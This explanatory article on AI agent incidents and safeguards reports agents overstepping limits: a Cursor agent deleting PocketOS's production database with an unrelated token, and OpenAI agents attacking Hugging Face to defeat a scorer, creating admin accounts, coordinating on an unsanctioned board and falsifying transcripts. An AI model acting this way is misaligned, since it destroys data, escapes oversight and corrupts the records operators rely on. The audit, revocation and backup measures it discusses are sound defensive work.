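### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. By Crane's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The request erased the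 production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

The model acted on the unchecked assumption that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. Railway required no confirmation and stored the backups with the original data. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules both failed to stop the agent. Such rules are written instructions to the model, so they are likely to fail whenever its judgement is poor.

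Within days, Railway recovered the three months of bookings that early reports had described as lost. According to Tom's Hardware, deletions sent through Railway's API had taken effect immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway has now extended its 48-hour delay to API deletions.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and newspapers widely quoted its answer as a confession. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model generates these explanations, like all its output, from the text in its context, so they are poor evidence of what caused the action. Records from the hosting provider, Railway, are better evidence. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, identifies the exact request that deleted the volume.

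### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A much larger case began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

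No person directed the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as set, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

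On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, according to the company's technical report. They changed cloud settings in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover these events, so the evidence for them is OpenAI's own account.

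### An organisation's own agents as insiders

Security teams call someone an "insider" if their legitimate access makes misuse easy. OpenAI's agents had this kind of access from the start. They were already on the company's network, and in May they built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

An organisation can treat its agents as possible insider threats without assuming they are malicious. This means giving each agent its own credentials, keeping it away from systems its task doesn't need, and monitoring it with something it cannot change. Requiring a second approval takes more care with agents than with employees, because one agent can easily influence another. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated over whether an action was authorised, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. Other agents refused to take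 part, but a second agent's approval is still weak protection, particularly if both run the same model.

The incident is an extreme case. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and later found that the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But PocketOS was using a commercial product for a routine task, and its agent also met an obstacle and used a credential nobody had given it for the job. Both cases suggest that an agent needs an acceptable way to stop and report failure. OpenAI says it now rewards its models for doing so when a task is broken or impossible.

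### What an audit record must hold

To reconstruct an agent's action, investigators need to know who requested it, what the agent had read, which tool call it made, which permission allowed the call, and what happened as a result. Ordinary logs usually contain only some of this information because each system records only what it can observe. Railway received a request to delete a volume, with a token that authorized the deletion. The Kubernetes API server likewise receives only a valid account's request for an action its role permits, whether the agent is making a sensible repair, making an honest mistake or following planted instructions.

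Shared credentials make attribution even harder. Many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the package service, so a log entry with it could have come from any of them.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that even a complete list of tool calls is not enough for an audit. The harness also moves information between the model's context, its stored history, its long-term memory and the outside world, and each transfer can go wrong. One example is compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary to save space. In tests they cite, compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set. If a summary drops "do not touch the payment settings", a later call that changes those settings looks normal in the tool log, because the log does not record the compaction that removed the limit.

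Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write a record at every such move. The record holds the time, the acting component, the responsible person, the approval in use, how many times the agent has already used that approval, and identifiers for the input and output text. The full text can stay in a separate, encrypted store, which matters for the shop because its logs contain customers' details.

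The model itself must not write the record, since it may misreport what it read or why it acted. To reveal later changes, each record also includes a hash, or short fingerprint, that depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, $H$ is the function that computes the fingerprint, and the vertical bars mean the two pieces are joined. Altering an old record changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute them all, so the store has to be somewhere the agent cannot write. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although all the falsification was small in scale. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran.

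### Tracing faults in long runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested their recorder on 240 multi-step runs. Half were normal, and half contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as a limit lost from a summary or an old approval reused after a rollback.

| What the harness recorded | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traces of agent activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
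| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Leaving out the links between pieces of text reduced correct tracing to 48.3%. Leaving out approvals and the state of the model's server reduced it to 65.0%. Recording added little overhead, with a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond per record and about half a megabyte for a thousand records. Checking whether a summary has kept a user's limits adds more overhead because it needs another model call.

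Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields, so the near-perfect score mostly confirms that the fields match the faults. The comparison is more informative about the ordinary logs, which lacked the information needed to find these causes. Real incidents will also include actions that bypass the harness, and the recorder would miss them. Like the provenance graph, the links may still leave an investigator with several candidate causes.

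Some agent errors are omissions. In a coding benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents neglected duties more often than they took forbidden actions. The harness can detect a missed backup only if it has recorded that the agent was supposed to make one.

### Withdrawing permission during a task

According to an international scientific assessment cited by Reid and colleagues, people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it. Longer failures leave time to intervene, provided that someone has the authority to act. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff traced it to an evaluation but decided they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must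 pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Closing the agent's chat window is a poor way to stop it, because tokens it has already obtained may stay valid until they expire, and a request that has reached its target will usually run to completion. Kubernetes, for example, stores a requested change as the cluster's desired state, and its control plane keeps working towards that state after the agent has gone. The shop should therefore first block changes at the enforcement gateway, then revoke the tokens, and then stop the agent's process and find out which requests had already gone through.

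Stopping an agent immediately can also do harm. For example, stopping it halfway through replacing a network route could leave the service disconnected. Multi-step changes need either a point where operators can safely interrupt them or a prepared way to finish or reverse the current step.

In other cases, the person wants to withdraw only part of a task. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to repair checkout and delete old releases, then decides to keep the releases. Shah and Kathrotia describe a method that links each permission to the part of the instruction it came from, so the harness can withdraw the permission to delete and leave the rest. The method improved safety and task success with three models, but on only two tasks. There is little other published evidence on revoking an agent's permission halfway through a job.

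### Sub-agents that keep running

An orphaned sub-agent keeps running after the agent that started it has ended. It may still hold a valid token and follow instructions that no longer apply. The harness has to record each delegation, including the parent, the task and the permissions passed on, so that operators can find orphans by comparing these records with the processes and tokens that are still active. Short-lived permissions that the parent must keep renewing are a useful second measure, because they lapse after the parent stops.

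OpenAI's response shows how easily a shutdown can miss a running model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model family was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version of the model still running with little traffic and shut it down too. This was a saved version rather than a sub-agent, but an inventory of what is running would have to include both.

Agents can also leave things behind when they stop running. The agents that gained administrator access on 19 July used material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. A search for orphans should therefore cover new accounts, keys and scheduled jobs as well as running processes.

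### Reversible and irreversible changes

The shop can reverse a new memory limit by restoring the old value. It cannot take back an email, a leaked password or a refund, though it can sometimes compensate for them. For many other changes, the shop can restore the setting but not undo its effects. For example, if checkout sends payments to the wrong address for an hour, restoring the correct address does not return the money.

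Owners can make some irreversible changes reversible by delaying them. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before deleting a storage volume. Abdelwahab explains that applying the change starts a separate workflow that deletes the volume later, which leaves time to cancel. Such a delay works only if it covers every way to delete the volume, and before April, deletions through Railway's API bypassed it. A delay is also unsuitable for a leaked credential or sensitive file, which the owner may need to remove at once.

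Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them too. PocketOS lost its backups along with its data. In another case, Claude Code ran a command through the infrastructure tool Terraform that wiped Alexey Grigorev's course website on AWS, and Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery snapshots were lost too. The trigger was a setup mistake on a new laptop, which, according to Fortune (2026), caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how the database was eventually restored. Backups are safer in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for.

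Undoing an agent's work also means undoing changes to the agent. Rewinding a conversation does not restore files the agent edited or remove notes it saved to memory. The server that runs the model may also keep intermediate calculations from the abandoned part of the conversation. In one study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

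### A failed configuration change at the shop

Suppose checkout starts reporting payment errors at 14:00, and an engineer asks the shop's agent to stop them. The agent reads the logs and an old ticket about a rehearsal in which engineers pointed checkout at the payment provider's test system and the errors went away. The agent proposes the same change. The test system's address is on the gateway's approved list because the shop uses it in its test cluster, and the engineer approves the change without recognising the address.

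The new setting takes effect at 14:07 and the errors stop, because the test system accepts every payment without collecting any money. The agent starts a sub-agent to watch the error rate for three hours and reapply the setting if the errors return. At 15:10, after checkout has accepted 640 orders, someone in finance notices that no payments have arrived since 14:07.

The cluster's log and a full audit record would hold quite different things:

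| Question | Cluster's log | Full audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | A service account | The engineer, through the agent |
| What had the agent read? | Nothing recorded | The checkout logs and the old ticket |
| What was the tool call? | A change to checkout's configuration | The same change, with the old and new addresses and the agent's stated reason |
| What permission allowed it? | The account's role | The role, and the engineer's approval at 14:05, used once |
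| What was the outcome? | Change accepted | Errors stopped, no money received, one sub-agent started |

With only the first record, the shop might spend an hour looking for an intruder. The full record leads directly to the ticket. Recovery could then go as follows:

1. The engineer blocks all of the agent's changes at the gateway. If the engineer restored the address first, the errors would return and the sub-agent would put the test address back.
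2. The delegation record shows the sub-agent, whose token is valid until 17:10. The engineer revokes the token and stops the process.
3. The engineer restores the previous address and makes a small real purchase to confirm that money arrives.
4. Staff hold the orders that have not shipped and ask those customers to pay again. For goods already sent, the shop can only request payment and accept some losses. A person should make these decisions, because messages to 640 customers are also irreversible.
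5. The engineer checks the agent's long-term memory for a note that the test address cures payment errors. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which memory systems often kept a claim but lost the restrictions on its use, which here would be the fact that the ticket described a rehearsal. The agent then starts again in a fresh session.

The model mistook a rehearsal step for a repair. A single address list for the test cluster and the live shop allowed the change, the same kind of mixing that let Replit's agent reach live data. The engineer's approval was not an effective safeguard, because the screen showed an address but not which system it belonged to. Separate lists for the two clusters would have blocked the change at 14:05. The original payment errors return as soon as the real address is restored, so the engineer still has to find their cause.
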